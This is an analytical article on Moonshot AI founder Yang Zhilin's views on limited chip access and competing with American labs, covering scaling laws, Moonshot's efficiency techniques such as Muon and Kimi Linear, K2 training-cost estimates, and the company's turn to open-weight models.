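# Yang Zhilin on limited computing power and competition with American AI labs

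## What has Yang Zhilin said about chips and the American lead?

Yang Zhilin (born 1992) is a Chinese computer scientist and the founder and chief executive of Moonshot AI, the Beijing company behind the Kimi AI models. He entered Tsinghua University in 2011, earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University, and has worked at Google Brain and Meta AI. He is the first author of two highly cited papers on language models, according to *Moonshot AI's AGI Vision* in the newsletter ChinaTalk. Transformer-XL let the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, handle much longer stretches of text, and XLNet improved how models learn the way parts of a text depend on each other. He also contributed to Pangu and Wudao, two of China's earliest large models.

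Moonshot was founded on March 1, 2023. Its Chinese name means "dark side of the moon", after the Pink Floyd album, which Fortune (2026) reports is Yang's favorite. Before starting the company, during a stay in the United States in the winter of 2022–23, Yang worked out one night how much it would cost to train a model and run it for users, and how many users there might be. He concluded that he needed at least $100 million within a few months. He told few people, because he thought nobody would believe he could raise it.

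Most of that money goes to compute, the processing power used to train and run AI models, which comes mainly from specialized chips called GPUs. The standard measure of a model's training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOPs, performed during training. Compute matters because of scaling laws, which describe how a model's error falls in a regular, measurable way as compute, data and the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) grow.

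American export controls limit how much computing power a Chinese company can get. In October 2022 the US government barred sales to China of chips that combined high processing speed with fast links to other chips. Nvidia, which designs most AI chips, responded with the H800, a version of its H100 with about the same processing speed but slower links. Training a large model spreads the work over thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, so slow links leave chips idle. In October 2023 a new rule dropped link speed as a criterion, which brought the H800 under the ban less than a year after its launch. An expert interviewed for Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* said the controls "constrained compute capacity for the Chinese AI labs" and that the labs "talk about it all the time."

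### The interviews of February 2024

Yang first spoke at length on the subject in two interviews published in February 2024, one by the Chinese research outlet Overseas Unicorn on February 21 and one by Tencent News on February 29. He was raising money at the time. Moonshot had taken in nearly 2 billion yuan in 2023 and was reportedly closing a round of more than $1 billion led by Alibaba.

Overseas Unicorn asked Yang whether a startup with few GPUs could still attempt a "moonshot". He answered that compute was one of several inputs, along with data and the model's architecture, and that improving the others would get more out of the same chips. But compute would have to keep growing too, he said, calling it "a necessary condition", because only scaling had really worked in 70 or 80 years of AI research. He told Tencent News that the chance of the scaling law eventually failing was "about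 0."

The best models of the day had taken between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOPs to train, and he was "quite confident" that Moonshot could reach his target of 10^26 within a year. An H100 or H800 can do roughly 10^15 operations per second at its peak, and perhaps 40% of that in a real training run. At that rate, 10,000 chips would need more than nine months to do 10^26 operations. The interviewers estimated that OpenAI had at least 100,000 H100s for its next model, enough to do the same run in about a month.

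In February 2024, Yang largely expected to be able to get the chips he needed. He told Tencent News that the market had been chaotic, with a machine priced at 260 one day and 340 the next, and he listed geopolitics among the causes. But supply had improved a lot, partly because companies that had given up on training their own models were selling their GPUs. He personally judged that GPUs would not be a major bottleneck for at least the next one to two years. He said this only four months after the ban on the H800. However, those companies had a limited number of GPUs to sell, and his reasoning supports a year or two of adequate supply at most, not the conclusion that the export controls were harmless.

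English translations of Yang's interview with Overseas Unicorn disagree about how much more money he thought it would take to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. One version has him say hundreds of billions of dollars, while ChinaTalk's has tens of billions. Yang explained that models had to grow by another two to three orders of magnitude. In the same interview he put the training cost of OpenAI's GPT-4 at several tens of millions of dollars, and 100 to 1,000 times that is between a few billion and several tens of billions. That fits ChinaTalk's version better, unless he was counting much more than the training run. Moonshot had far less than either sum. Yang planned to reach it by having each generation of products earn money for the next generation of models.

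OpenAI had just shown Sora, its video generator, and no Chinese company had yet matched GPT-4, so Tencent News asked Yang whether the American and Chinese AI industries were drifting apart. Yang called the American lead "an objective fact" and said it would last for some time, but he thought the actual gap might be shrinking. He agreed with the interviewer's suggestion that technology follows an S-shaped curve, steep at first and then flatter, which gives latecomers a chance to close in. He said that in another two or three years the top Chinese companies would have better infrastructure, more talent and a stronger research culture, and would then be more likely to lead in some respects.

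There is some tension between this and his near-certainty about scaling. If more compute reliably makes better models, the side with more compute should stay ahead. The mathematics of scaling laws offers a partial way out, although Yang did not spell it out. The error that training can remove falls roughly as a power of compute:

$$E = kC^{-\alpha}$$

Here C is compute, and k and α are positive constants that researchers find by experiment. A lab with ten times its rival's compute then has an error 10^(−α) times as large as the rival's, whatever the scale, but the absolute difference between the two errors shrinks as both labs add compute. The gap can therefore narrow even while the leader keeps its full hardware advantage. This requires the follower's compute to grow as fast as the leader's, which the export controls are meant to prevent.

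### "Tech vision" and the small company

Yang said that a company with a fraction of OpenAI's hardware has a chance if it has "tech vision", a phrase he used in English. It means judging early what the next important step will be and committing the company to it before everyone else agrees.

Yang argued, roughly, that a lab that only repeats what others have proven starts late, has no time to iterate and ends up as a follower. In Yang's account, OpenAI got its lead by settling on a direction around 2018, when many researchers thought it was crazy, and working on it for years. Money alone clearly wasn't enough, Yang argued, since Google had plenty and had still struggled to match GPT-4's real performance. Yang did not find GPT-4's training cost frightening, and thought a challenger most needed a good idea of what GPT-5 and GPT-6 would look like.

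His main example was long context, a model's ability to take in a very long text at once. Moonshot chose this direction in February or March 2023, and Kimi could read 200,000 Chinese characters when it came out that October. Yang said it beat OpenAI's models in many specific uses. He also thought OpenAI's image generator, DALL-E 3, was at least a generation behind that of Midjourney, a much smaller company. He saw a lot of room for this kind of differentiation. In his view, every lab shared the same foundation, predicting the next piece of text at ever larger scale, and OpenAI was ahead in that work. But nobody had yet found a single way for models to represent every kind of data, or a way for them to keep improving without new human data. Labs that made progress on those problems could build quite different abilities on the shared foundation.

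The examples show that OpenAI wasn't ahead in everything, but they are weaker evidence that foresight can make up for having fewer chips over the long run. Midjourney did one thing well, and a lead in long context was hard to keep. On February 15, 2024, days before the first interview appeared, Google announced Gemini 1.5 Pro with a context of up to a million tokens (the small units of text, often parts of words, that models read and write).

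Yang made a related argument about Moonshot's size. The company had about 80 employees in February 2024, and at a press event that November he said it had always had the fewest people and the highest ratio of GPUs to people among the large-model startups. Moonshot had just cut back its other products to concentrate on Kimi. He said that if it ran three businesses at once, it would be doing what the big companies do and would have no advantage left. A high ratio lets each researcher run more experiments, but it is a poor measure of how many GPUs a company has, because a company can raise the ratio by hiring fewer people. Yang was also comparing Moonshot with other startups, not with OpenAI.

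By then he also expected compute to go to different uses. He thought pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from a huge fixed body of text, had room for perhaps another half or full generation of models. After that the key would be reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by attempting problems and getting feedback on the results. He said this was still scaling, by a different method. In February 2024 he had made a bolder version of this prediction, that by 2026 a lab might use ten times as much compute to have models generate data for themselves as to train on that data. Generating data doesn't need one enormous cluster, since many separate sites can share the work. Yang offered this as an answer to energy shortages, but it would also suit a company that cannot assemble 100,000 chips in one place.

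Yang did not want Moonshot to become a national champion. When Tencent News asked whether he wanted to build the "Chinese OpenAI", he said, "We don't want to do 'China's' anything", and added that he didn't necessarily want to build an OpenAI either. He thought AGI companies had to be global, and that one able to operate only in a protected regional market would not last. By that standard, Moonshot has to compete directly with the American labs as well as its domestic rivals.

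### The hardware answer of November 2025

The most quoted statement about Moonshot's chips probably isn't Yang's. It comes from an answer in a Reddit question session that he and two colleagues, Zhou Xinyu and Wu Yuxin, held on November 11, 2025, a few days after releasing the model Kimi K2 Thinking. According to the answer, the team used H800s connected by InfiniBand, a fast networking standard. These were weaker than the best chips in the United States, and the team had fewer chips than American labs did, but it put every card to full use.

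Press reports don't attribute the answer about H800s to Yang himself. Lv (2025), in *Moonshot AI's CEO Says Reported USD4.6 Million Cost of Training Kimi K2*, credits Yang with an answer about training costs but credits "the Kimi team" with the one about H800s. Zhang (2025), writing for the business site TMTPost, similarly attributes the line about driving the chips to their limits to engineers. Moonshot AI's *Kimi Founder's AMA Recap* doesn't settle the matter, because it labels every answer "Kimi Team" and leaves out the one about hardware. It is safest to treat the answer as Moonshot's, given in a session Yang took part in, and not to quote it as his own words.

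Nvidia had been unable to sell the H800 to China legally for two years, so Moonshot was competing with the latest American models on a chip it could no longer order from the manufacturer. The recap contains another sign that computing power was scarce. A user asked about a one-million-token context, and the team replied that it had built one before but that it was "too expensive to serve at that moment". Yang had founded the company on long-context technology.

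Yang himself answered a question about a rumored training cost of $4.6 million, which he said was not an official number. Lv reports that he told users the true cost was hard to quantify "because a major part is research and experiments". This matters for the argument about tech vision, because judging the next step early takes a lot of trial and error, which requires chips.

### Yang and his peers in January 2026

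Other leading Chinese researchers have been much blunter. Tsinghua University and the model company Zhipu held a summit called AGI-Next in Beijing on January 10, 2026, and ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026) gives an abridged translation. Lin Junyang, then the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, estimated that American compute might be 10 to 100 times China's. When the moderator then asked how likely it was that the world's leading AI company would be Chinese in three to five years, Lin said 20%, and called even that "already very optimistic". Tang Jie, Zhipu's founder and chief scientist, had warned in his talk that the gap with the United States "might still be widening". He explained that most American models are closed, so China's success with openly published models could make it look closer to the frontier than it was.

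Neither estimate is Yang Zhilin's. He gave a talk at the summit, mainly about getting more out of each token of training data and about long context, but he did not sit on the panel that discussed China's chances. The "Professor Yang" the moderator calls on in the transcript is Yang Qiang of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, who answered hopefully that China had also caught up quickly after the internet began in America.

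Lin's main worry on the panel was how labs spend their compute. He said American labs put a huge amount of it into research on the next generation of models, while at Alibaba "just fulfilling delivery requirements" used up most of what the company had. If that holds for Moonshot too, the chip shortage hurts the exploratory work that tech vision depends on. Yao Shunyu, an AI researcher at Tencent who had worked at OpenAI, was more optimistic but made a similar point. He said that once someone has shown that a method works, Chinese teams can do it better with very few GPUs, and that the open question is whether they can pioneer a new one. Yang has claimed since 2024 that a small company can do so.

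Lin also made the best argument for Yang's side. He said rich labs waste GPUs and have little incentive to tune their algorithms and hardware to each other, which poor labs have to do. He thought this might lead to innovation, but that it wasn't very likely.

Yang's talk touched on competition only indirectly. In ChinaTalk's summary, he argued that intelligence is not interchangeable the way electricity is, because tokens from different models are not the same. In February 2024 he had said that AGI would become just like electricity, but over 50 years, so the two remarks don't strictly contradict each other. If tokens do differ in quality, a lab with fewer chips can win users without producing as many tokens as its rivals.

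### Efficiency as the answer, March 2026

By the spring of 2026 Yang was talking about compute mainly in terms of efficiency. On March 18, Beijing time, he spoke at GTC, Nvidia's annual conference. Li (2026) reported the speech for the Chinese news site Huanqiu in *月之暗面Kimi杨植麟 GTC 2026 演讲*. According to Li, Yang said that scaling was no longer just a matter of piling up resources. Labs had to improve computing efficiency, long-range memory and the automated cooperation of many AI agents, and the gains would multiply. For example, three twofold improvements would make an eightfold one, which is close to the lower end of Lin's estimate of the American advantage and far from the upper end. This comparison favors Moonshot, since the three gains are of different kinds and American labs can pursue them too.

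A week later, on March 25, he gave a keynote at the opening of the Zhongguancun Forum, a large state-backed technology conference in Beijing. He said that building large models essentially means turning more energy into intelligence. Li (2026), in *2026中关村论坛|杨植麟*, reports that he called scaling the foundation of all past progress in AI but described it as a contest over how efficiently a lab makes that conversion, not just how much energy or compute it adds. He had used a similar image in 2024, when he compared AI to a black box with a power cord and a data cord and said that the next generation would have to unplug the data cord and run on electricity alone. He also predicted at the forum that AI would increasingly lead AI research itself, setting its own training tasks and trying out new designs, which would save human labor but take even more compute.

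His emphasis had clearly shifted since 2024, when he told interviewers that supply had improved and that he would soon reach 10^26 FLOPs, but his underlying view had changed less. He had said from the start that labs compete on how much they get out of each operation, and in 2026 he still treated scaling as the basis of everything.

A panel at the same forum on March 27 discussed the shortage more concretely, but the specifics in Caixin's *OpenClaw Craze Is Driving Next Phase of AI Development, Insiders Say* (2026) come from people other than Yang. Zhang Peng, the chief executive of Zhipu, said that users now expected models to do long tasks instead of just conversing, and that his company had raised its prices because such tasks use much more compute. Xia Lixue, a co-founder of the computing company Infinigence AI, was seeing token use double every two weeks. At that pace, it would have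 grown about sixteenfold between late January and the panel.

Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 in July 2026 worried investors. Fortune reported that shares in SoftBank, which traders often treat as a stand-in for OpenAI, fell by 9%, and that Nvidia briefly lost its place as the world's most valuable company. The chip shortage continued, however. The expert interviewed by Scientific American saw an advantage for Moonshot in letting others run its model, because its influence could then grow even if it lacked the hardware to serve every user itself.

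## How does Moonshot try to get more from fewer chips?

In 2024 Yang said that, when choosing research projects, one should not use a new algorithm where scaling will do, because an algorithm's main value is to make scaling work better. Most of Moonshot's published research fits this rule. It keeps the transformer and next-token prediction, and aims to train a bigger or better model with the same number of operations. The company also had little choice, as its president, Yutong Zhang, said in early 2026 that it could not simply scale up its compute.

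### Mixture of experts

Each layer of a transformer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. A mixture of experts replaces the feed-forward part with many smaller networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to only a few of them. The model can then have far more parameters than it uses for each token. Yang told Overseas Unicorn in February 2024 that this changes the scaling law, because it allows more parameters for the same FLOPs. He also said that a trillion-parameter "dense" model, which uses every parameter for every token, would definitely beat a model with hundreds of billions, and that labs were making tradeoffs because inference cost too much.

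Kimi K2, released in July 2025, has 1.04 trillion parameters but uses only about 32 billion of them for each token. Each layer sends a token to 8 of its 384 experts, which are smaller networks within the model, plus one that processes every token. For the technical report *Kimi K2* (2025), the Kimi team trained small models with the same number of active experts but different totals. Raising the ratio of total to active experts from 8 to 48 cut the FLOPs needed to reach a given error by a factor of 1.69. But DeepSeek-V3, the Chinese model whose design K2 closely follows, already had a ratio of 32, and going from 32 to 48 cut the FLOPs by a factor of only 1.15.

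The team further reduced the computation needed for inference by giving K2 half as many attention heads (parallel copies of the attention mechanism) as DeepSeek-V3. Doubling the number of heads would have lowered the error by only 0.5% to 1.2%, but processing a text of 128,000 tokens would have taken 83% more operations.

Mixture-of-experts models are awkward to train on H800s because the experts sit on different chips and tokens must travel between them over the H800's slow links. Moonshot therefore scheduled K2's training so that the chips exchanged tokens for one batch while computing on another.

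### The Muon optimizer

An optimizer is the rule that turns a model's errors into changes to its parameters. The standard one, AdamW, sets the size of the change for each parameter separately. Muon, which the researcher Keller Jordan and colleagues published in 2024, treats a layer's parameters as a matrix and adjusts the matrix as a whole. It had worked well on small models. Liu, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training*, adapted it to larger ones, and Yang is the last of the paper's listed authors. At each training step t, their version does this:

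$$M_t = \mu M_{t-1} + G_t$$

$$O_t = (M_t M_t^{\top})^{-1/2} M_t$$

$$W_t = W_{t-1} - \eta\left(0.2\sqrt{\max(A,B)}\;O_t + \lambda W_{t-1}\right)$$

W is the layer's matrix of parameters, with A rows and B columns. G is the gradient, which gives the direction in which the error rises fastest, and M is a running sum of gradients, with older ones fading at a rate set by μ. An ordinary method would change W in proportion to M, but a few directions usually dominate M, so the model would learn mostly along those. Muon's middle line keeps all the directions in M but makes them equally strong. The singular value decomposition writes M as UΣVᵀ, where Σ holds the strengths, and Muon replaces every strength with 1, which leaves UVᵀ. Computing this exactly would be slow, so Muon approximates it with five rounds of matrix multiplication, which GPUs do very fast.

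The last line takes a step of size η and contains Moonshot's two fixes. The term λW, called weight decay, shrinks all the parameters slightly at every step. In a test on a model with 800 million parameters, trained on 100 billion tokens, Muon without weight decay started fast, but some parameters then grew too large. The square root cancels an unwanted effect of the matrix's shape on the size of the step, and the 0.2 makes the steps about as large as AdamW's, so a lab can reuse its AdamW settings.

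To compare the optimizers, the team trained dense models of five sizes, from 399 million to 1.5 billion parameters, on 9 to 39 billion tokens. They searched for the best settings for AdamW and used the same settings for Muon, which if anything favors AdamW. Muon needed about 52% of the FLOPs that AdamW did to reach the same error. This is the twofold gain in token efficiency that Yang presented at the AGI-Next summit in January 2026.

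The team then trained Moonlight, a mixture-of-experts model with 16 billion parameters. After 1.2 trillion tokens of training, they compared it with a copy trained using AdamW. Moonlight scored 37.2 on the programming test HumanEval, against 29.3 for the copy. The two were almost equal on the general knowledge test MMLU, at 60.4 and 60.2, and Moonlight did slightly worse on one reasoning test.

It's doubtful that the gain stays twofold in very large runs. The curves that Liu and colleagues fitted to their results have the power-law form, with C as compute:

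$$L_{\text{Muon}} = 2.506\,C^{-0.052} \qquad L_{\text{AdamW}} = 2.608\,C^{-0.054}$$

AdamW's exponent is slightly larger, so its error falls a little faster and Muon's advantage shrinks with scale. At the size of Kimi K2, the curves imply a gain of only about 1.4 times. That estimate is uncertain because it is extrapolated from much smaller models, and a change in the third decimal place of either exponent would alter it a lot.

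Tests by others mostly show smaller gains. PyTorch, the open-source software project, reports that at 1.5 billion parameters Muon reached a fixed level of performance about 25% faster than AdamW. *NorMuon*, a paper on a refined version of Muon, reports that at 1.1 billion parameters the refinement was 21.74% ahead of Adam and 11.31% ahead of Muon, which implies that plain Muon was only about 10% ahead of Adam. The largest of these comparisons, in *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026), used models of 30 and 72 billion parameters. Muon matched or beat AdamW at the usual batch size (the amount of text processed per step) and kept improving with larger batches, while AdamW did not. Muon's advantage seems well supported, but a factor of two looks like the top of the range.

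### QK-Clip and rewritten text

Muon also introduced a risk of unstable training. In attention, each token has a "query", a list of numbers representing the kind of information relevant to it, and a "key", a list representing the information it contains. The product of one token's query and another's key is a score, or logit, that determines how much weight the second token gets when the model processes the first. When the Kimi team trained a model of 53 billion parameters with plain Muon, the largest scores quickly passed 1,000. Scores that high often cause sudden jumps in the error and can ruin a training run, which is a serious loss for a company with few chips.

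The team's remedy, QK-Clip, finds the largest score that each attention head h produces in a batch:

$$S^{h}_{\max} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}}\,\max_{i,j}\; q_i \cdot k_j$$

Here d is the length of the query and key vectors. If S exceeds a threshold τ, QK-Clip computes γ = τ / S and multiplies the parameters that produce the head's queries and those that produce its keys by √γ each. Because the score is a product of queries and keys, this multiplies it by γ. In practice only a few heads exceed the threshold, and the method leaves the rest unchanged. With τ set to 100, K2's scores rose to the limit early in training and came down on their own after about 30% of the training steps. K2 trained on all 15.5 trillion tokens without a single jump in the error.

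High-quality text is limited too, and training on the same text many times brings diminishing returns, so the team had a language model rewrite it in different styles. An early version of K2 trained ten times on the original text answered 23.8% of a set of factual questions correctly, while one trained once on each of ten rewrites answered 28.9%. For K2 itself, the team rewrote each collection at most twice.

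### Kimi Linear

Muon and QK-Clip reduce the computing power needed for training. Kimi Linear, an experimental model that Moonshot released in October 2025, is mainly meant to reduce the computation and memory needed to process long texts. In ordinary attention, the model compares each new token's query with the keys of all earlier tokens and then mixes their "values", the information they pass on. The model must keep all those keys and values in memory, and the work per token grows with the length of the text.

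Linear attention avoids this by leaving out the softmax, the step that turns the scores into percentages. *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, from the technical newsletter codepointer, explains that without the softmax, an earlier token i contributes (q·kᵢ)vᵢ to the output, which equals qᵀ(kᵢvᵢᵀ). The product of the token's key and value, kᵢvᵢᵀ, doesn't depend on the query q, so the model can add these products into one matrix S as it reads and throw the individual keys and values away. In Moonshot's design, S is 128 by 128 for each head, however long the text is.

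A matrix of fixed size can hold only so much, and similar keys overwrite each other. Moonshot's version, Kimi Delta Attention, manages the space with this update:

$$S_t = (I - \beta_t k_t k_t^{\top})\,\mathrm{Diag}(\alpha_t)\,S_{t-1} + \beta_t k_t v_t^{\top}$$

Diag(α) fades each row of the memory at its own rate. The bracket then removes what the memory currently returns for the new key, and the last term writes the new value in its place. β sets how strongly the new value replaces the old one. The memory still can't reliably return an exact word from far back, so Moonshot uses three of these layers for every layer of full attention. Only the full-attention layers, one in four, keep a store that grows with the text, so a long text needs up to three quarters less memory.

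According to codepointer's figures, the same mix in Kimi K3 needs about 28 gigabytes of memory for a text of a million tokens, compared with about 107 for full attention in every layer. For texts shorter than about 2,900 tokens, the mix uses slightly more memory than full attention. Moonshot said in November 2025 that a million-token context was too expensive to serve, but K3 offered one eight months later.

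For the paper *Kimi Linear*, the team trained a model with the mixed design and a full-attention counterpart on the same 1.4 trillion tokens. The mixed model, which has 48 billion parameters with 3 billion active, did better on every task they tested. According to ChinaTalk's summary of Yang's January 2026 talk, the design also gives a speedup of 6 to 10 times.

MiniMax, a rival Chinese lab, came to the opposite conclusion. It had built earlier models mostly on linear attention, which takes less computing power, but returned to full attention for its M2 model of October 2025 because it considered full attention more reliable. Its conclusion deserves weight because it had tried linear attention in its own products, while Kimi Linear was a fairly small experiment. K3 has since shown that the mixed design can work in a very large model, but not how much the design reduces quality, since there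 is no full-attention K3 to compare it with.

### What Kimi K3 added

Moonshot's next flagship, *Kimi K2.5* (2026), mainly improved on K2's abilities. The team trained it on text and images together and taught it to divide a task among several agents working in parallel, which saves time but not necessarily compute. The larger design changes came with K3 in July 2026. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, 104 billion of them active, and each layer sends a token to 16 of 896 experts. These experts work on a compressed version of the token, half as wide as in K2, which halves the traffic between chips.

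Moonshot also changed how information passes between layers in K3. Normally each layer adds its output to a running total, so later layers receive all the earlier outputs as one sum. With "attention residuals", a layer can give different weights to different earlier outputs. Storing every layer's output would use too much memory, so K3 groups its layers into eight blocks and weights those instead, according to Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review*.

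Most of K3's parameters are stored in 4 bits each, rather than the more common 16. This shrinks its 2.8 trillion parameters from 5.6 terabytes to roughly 1.5. It also speeds up answers, because a chip generating text spends much of its time fetching parameters from memory. Rounding parameters this coarsely would normally hurt quality, so Moonshot trained the model with the rounding in place from the fine-tuning stage onward, which let it adapt. The savings are mostly in inference. Moonshot considered 8-bit arithmetic for training K2, but early tests suggested a risk to quality, so the team used 8 bits only to store some intermediate results.

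The technical report *Kimi K3* (2026) states that K3's recipe reaches the same error as K2's with about 2.5 times fewer FLOPs. This is Moonshot's own figure, and it covers the architecture, training settings and data together. K3 does about three times as much computation per token as K2, as Yang's 2024 rule would suggest, so Moonshot did not use the gain to save money.

### What did it cost to train Kimi K2?

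The rumor that K2 Thinking cost $4.6 million to train is easy to check roughly. Training takes about six operations per active parameter per token, two to make a prediction and four to work out the corrections. For K2 that gives:

$$6 \times (32 \times 10^{9}) \times (15.5 \times 10^{12}) \approx 3 \times 10^{24}\ \text{FLOPs}$$

That is about a thirtieth of the 10^26 that Yang had expected to reach within a year of February 2024. An H800 can do about 9.9 × 10^14 operations per second in the 16-bit format that K2 used. Assuming the chips ran at 40% of that peak and cost $2 an hour, the job took about 2.1 million GPU-hours and cost $4.2 million. At 36% of the peak, it would have cost $4.6 million.

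So the rumored figure is a plausible cost for one successful pre-training run of K2, the model on which K2 Thinking is based, but a poor measure of what Moonshot spent. It leaves out failed runs, the later reinforcement learning, salaries, and the smaller experiments behind Muon, QK-Clip and the choice of 384 experts. Yang made the same point about research and experiments in his Reddit reply, and Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* supports it with estimates for OpenAI and two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Zhipu.

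A better optimizer reduces the computing power needed for experiments as well as the final run. Moonshot also designed its training system to run on any multiple of 256 GPUs with the same setup, so small tests and large runs don't need separate engineering. But research still involves testing ideas that fail, and a lab with ten times the chips can test many more ideas.

### Can efficiency make up for fewer chips?

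Moonshot's own figures for its gains are 2 times for Muon, 1.15 for having more experts than DeepSeek-V3, and 2.5 for K3 over K2. Multiplying them gives a generous estimate of a little under 6. If Lin Junyang's estimate of a 10- to 100-fold American advantage is right, a gap of about 2 to 17 times remains. This assumes that the American labs have found no improvements of their own since AdamW, though they almost certainly have.

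A lab with far fewer chips can still be fairly close in error, because the scaling curves are flat. On Moonshot's fitted curve for Muon, ten times the compute lowers the error by only about 11%, and a hundred times lowers it by about 21%. How much such a difference matters to users is harder to say, because small reductions in error can bring noticeable new abilities.

The other difficulty is that Moonshot publishes its methods, for reasons related to its turn to open models, so its rivals can use them too. Muon spread within about a year. *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026) found that the leading open mixture-of-experts models with published recipes were trained with Muon as their main optimizer. Zhipu used it for GLM-4.5 and GLM-5. NVIDIA now supports it in its training software and has tested it by training Kimi K2's design on 256 of its GB300 chips, which are far more powerful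 than H800s. If a rival with ten times Moonshot's compute gets the same twofold gain, it still has ten times Moonshot's effective compute.

Yang saw this differently in 2024, when he told Overseas Unicorn that everyone was following the scaling law and that the extra efficiency each lab found was its own differentiating advantage. If a lab publishes its method, that advantage lasts only until others copy it. His argument is stronger if the advantage lies in finding the next method sooner, and Moonshot's record from Muon to K3 is some evidence that it can keep doing so. The closed American labs don't publish their methods, so outsiders can't tell whether Moonshot's are better.

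Moonshot may also be able to devote a larger share of its chips to training. Interconnects' *Kimi K3* argues that Chinese labs have far less compute than American ones but can put a larger share of it into training, because AI use took off later in China. But Lin said that serving customers took most of Alibaba's compute. Both could be true, since Alibaba has a large cloud business to supply. If Kimi becomes popular, Moonshot will also have to use much of its compute to serve customers.

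Only days before K3's release, according to The Decoder, the research firm SemiAnalysis had written that Chinese labs were "simply too compute poor to truly reach the frontier". Moonshot says K3 trails the best American models, so the release didn't strictly refute that claim, though many people had expected a wider gap. But Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, thought K3 performed about as one would expect of a Kimi model with 2.8 trillion parameters, and he noted that a preliminary estimate put it exactly on the existing trend line for Chinese models. If that estimate is right, Moonshot's efficiency gains help keep Chinese labs on their trend rather than move them above it. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) also describes Anthropic's accusation that Moonshot trained on the answers of American models. If the accusation is true, some of Moonshot's apparent efficiency came from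 other companies' compute.

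## Why did Yang turn from closed models to open ones?

Since July 2025, Moonshot's flagship models have been open-weight, meaning that the company publishes their parameters (weights) and anyone with enough hardware can run or adapt them. Yang calls this "open source", though Scientific American explains that the term strictly also requires enough information and code for outsiders to study how a model was made. Seventeen months before the first of these releases, Yang thought a leading company would be wrong to publish its model this way.

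He set out that view in his February 2024 interview with Tencent News. He said open models were behind closed ones and the gap didn't look temporary. Anyone could once contribute to open-source software, but large models were developed centrally even when the result was open, and many outside contributions "may not have been validated with compute." A volunteer can test a fix to an ordinary program on a laptop, but testing an idea for improving a large model requires training a large model with it. Yang expected talent and capital to gather in closed labs, so closed models would win in the end. He thought it "most likely unreasonable" for a company with a leading model to publish it. Companies that were behind might publish theirs to disrupt the market, he said, because those models were worthless anyway.

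Another reason was that Yang expected user data to eventually matter more than improvements to the underlying model, as he told Overseas Unicorn that month. A lab that publishes its weights can't count on getting this data from people who run the model elsewhere. Yang thought Midjourney was already benefiting from user data, while Stable Diffusion, an open image model, was in an awkward position because its users were too dispersed.

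These were conventional opinions. *Beyond Kimi K3* (2026), by CISS, a research center at Tsinghua University, says many in the industry used to think advanced AI would belong almost entirely to closed models. But Yang did see a social case for openness. According to AI Proem's *Moonshot AI's Founder*, a newsletter profile that draws on a podcast he recorded around 2024, he feared that AI could end up under the control of a few and thought open, personalized models could help prevent that. The profile paraphrases him, and the date of the remark is uncertain. This view is compatible with the Tencent interview, because openness can benefit society while hurting the company that opens its models.

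### DeepSeek and the release of Kimi K2

In January 2025 DeepSeek, a lab in Hangzhou, released an open model that The Wire China describes as on a par with those of its American rivals. Moonshot's Kimi models were still closed. Tony Peng, who writes the newsletter Recode China AI, told the magazine that Moonshot had been one of the hottest companies of 2024 but lost momentum after DeepSeek's success. Moonshot then began publishing its own models, and on July 11, 2025, it released Kimi K2 with its weights.

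According to AI Proem, developers downloaded K2 more than 100,000 times in 48 hours from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. K2 soon overtook xAI's Grok-4 in use on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. Peng credited K2 with restoring Moonshot's momentum.

The timing suggests that Moonshot was reacting to DeepSeek. Kyle Chan, a researcher on Chinese technology who was then at Princeton, read it that way. He told The Wire China that once a leading company does something, "it's safer to follow that path than to not", and that this happens in many Chinese industries. But Chan was an outside observer. Yang gave a long interview that summer to Zhang Xiaojun, the journalist who had questioned him for Tencent News. The AI Corner's *Yang Zhilin's Agent Playbook* appears to summarize that interview, although it presents the interview as new in July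 2026. None of the ten points it lists, which include agents, Muon and the shortage of good training data, is a reason for opening K2.

The Reddit session of November 2025 included an exchange about whether Moonshot might keep a larger model closed if models became more dangerous. Moonshot's recap doesn't name the speaker, so the exchange is weak evidence of Yang's personal view. It concerned danger as a reason for secrecy, whereas the reason Yang had given in 2024 was purely commercial.

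### The reasons Yang gave in March 2026

Yang made his fullest public case for open models on March 25, 2026, in a keynote at the Zhongguancun Forum in Beijing. According to GMT8 Press' *Kimi Yang Zhilin* (2026), he said that open models such as Kimi K2.5 were becoming a new standard, and that hardware makers often had to test their chips on open models to prove that the chips had improved. NVIDIA's test of K2's design fits this description. A chip maker can't freely run a competitor's closed model on its own hardware, but it can download Kimi. If chip makers also tune their products for Kimi, Moonshot benefits from engineering work it doesn't have to pay for, though so does everyone else who runs the model.

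He made an economic argument in an interview the same day, reported in China Daily's *Moonshot AI founder talks about future plans as Musk praises work*. He predicted that if open and closed models reached similar ability, the open ones could come to dominate, because more developers, applications and sales channels would form around them. Closed models would keep a share of the market, but open ones might produce more tokens in total and therefore more economic value. He also thought the bottleneck might move from the models to how fast companies could build "token factories", the data centers that run the models.

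Yang's argument is conditional. In 2024 he had denied that open models would catch up, but the two views are consistent if he thought the facts had changed. He also measures success by the tokens that everyone produces with open models, many of which earn Moonshot nothing directly.

Yang also had political reasons to put it this way. The forum is state-backed, and China Daily is a state newspaper. AI Proem had already described open source in China as a "top-down driven movement" in August 2025, and Xi Jinping called for open source and sharing at a conference in Shanghai in July 2026. Yang told China Daily that sharing models could give China an edge over more closed ecosystems, though two years earlier he had said he didn't want to do "China's" anything. He may well believe both parts of the case, but a founder speaking at such an event was unlikely to argue for closed models.

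None of these statements gives Moonshot's shortage of chips as a reason. That explanation comes mainly from Chan. In July 2026 Chan, by then at the Brookings Institution, told Scientific American that limited compute makes publishing weights more attractive to Chinese labs but doesn't fully explain why they do it.

### Using other companies' chips

Chan argues that a closed lab has to supply the chips for all its users, whether it owns or rents them. If Moonshot publishes Kimi's weights, cloud companies can serve the model from data centers they have already built, including some with chips that export controls keep out of China. In Chan's words, "you basically unlock all that extra compute capacity that other people have invested in".

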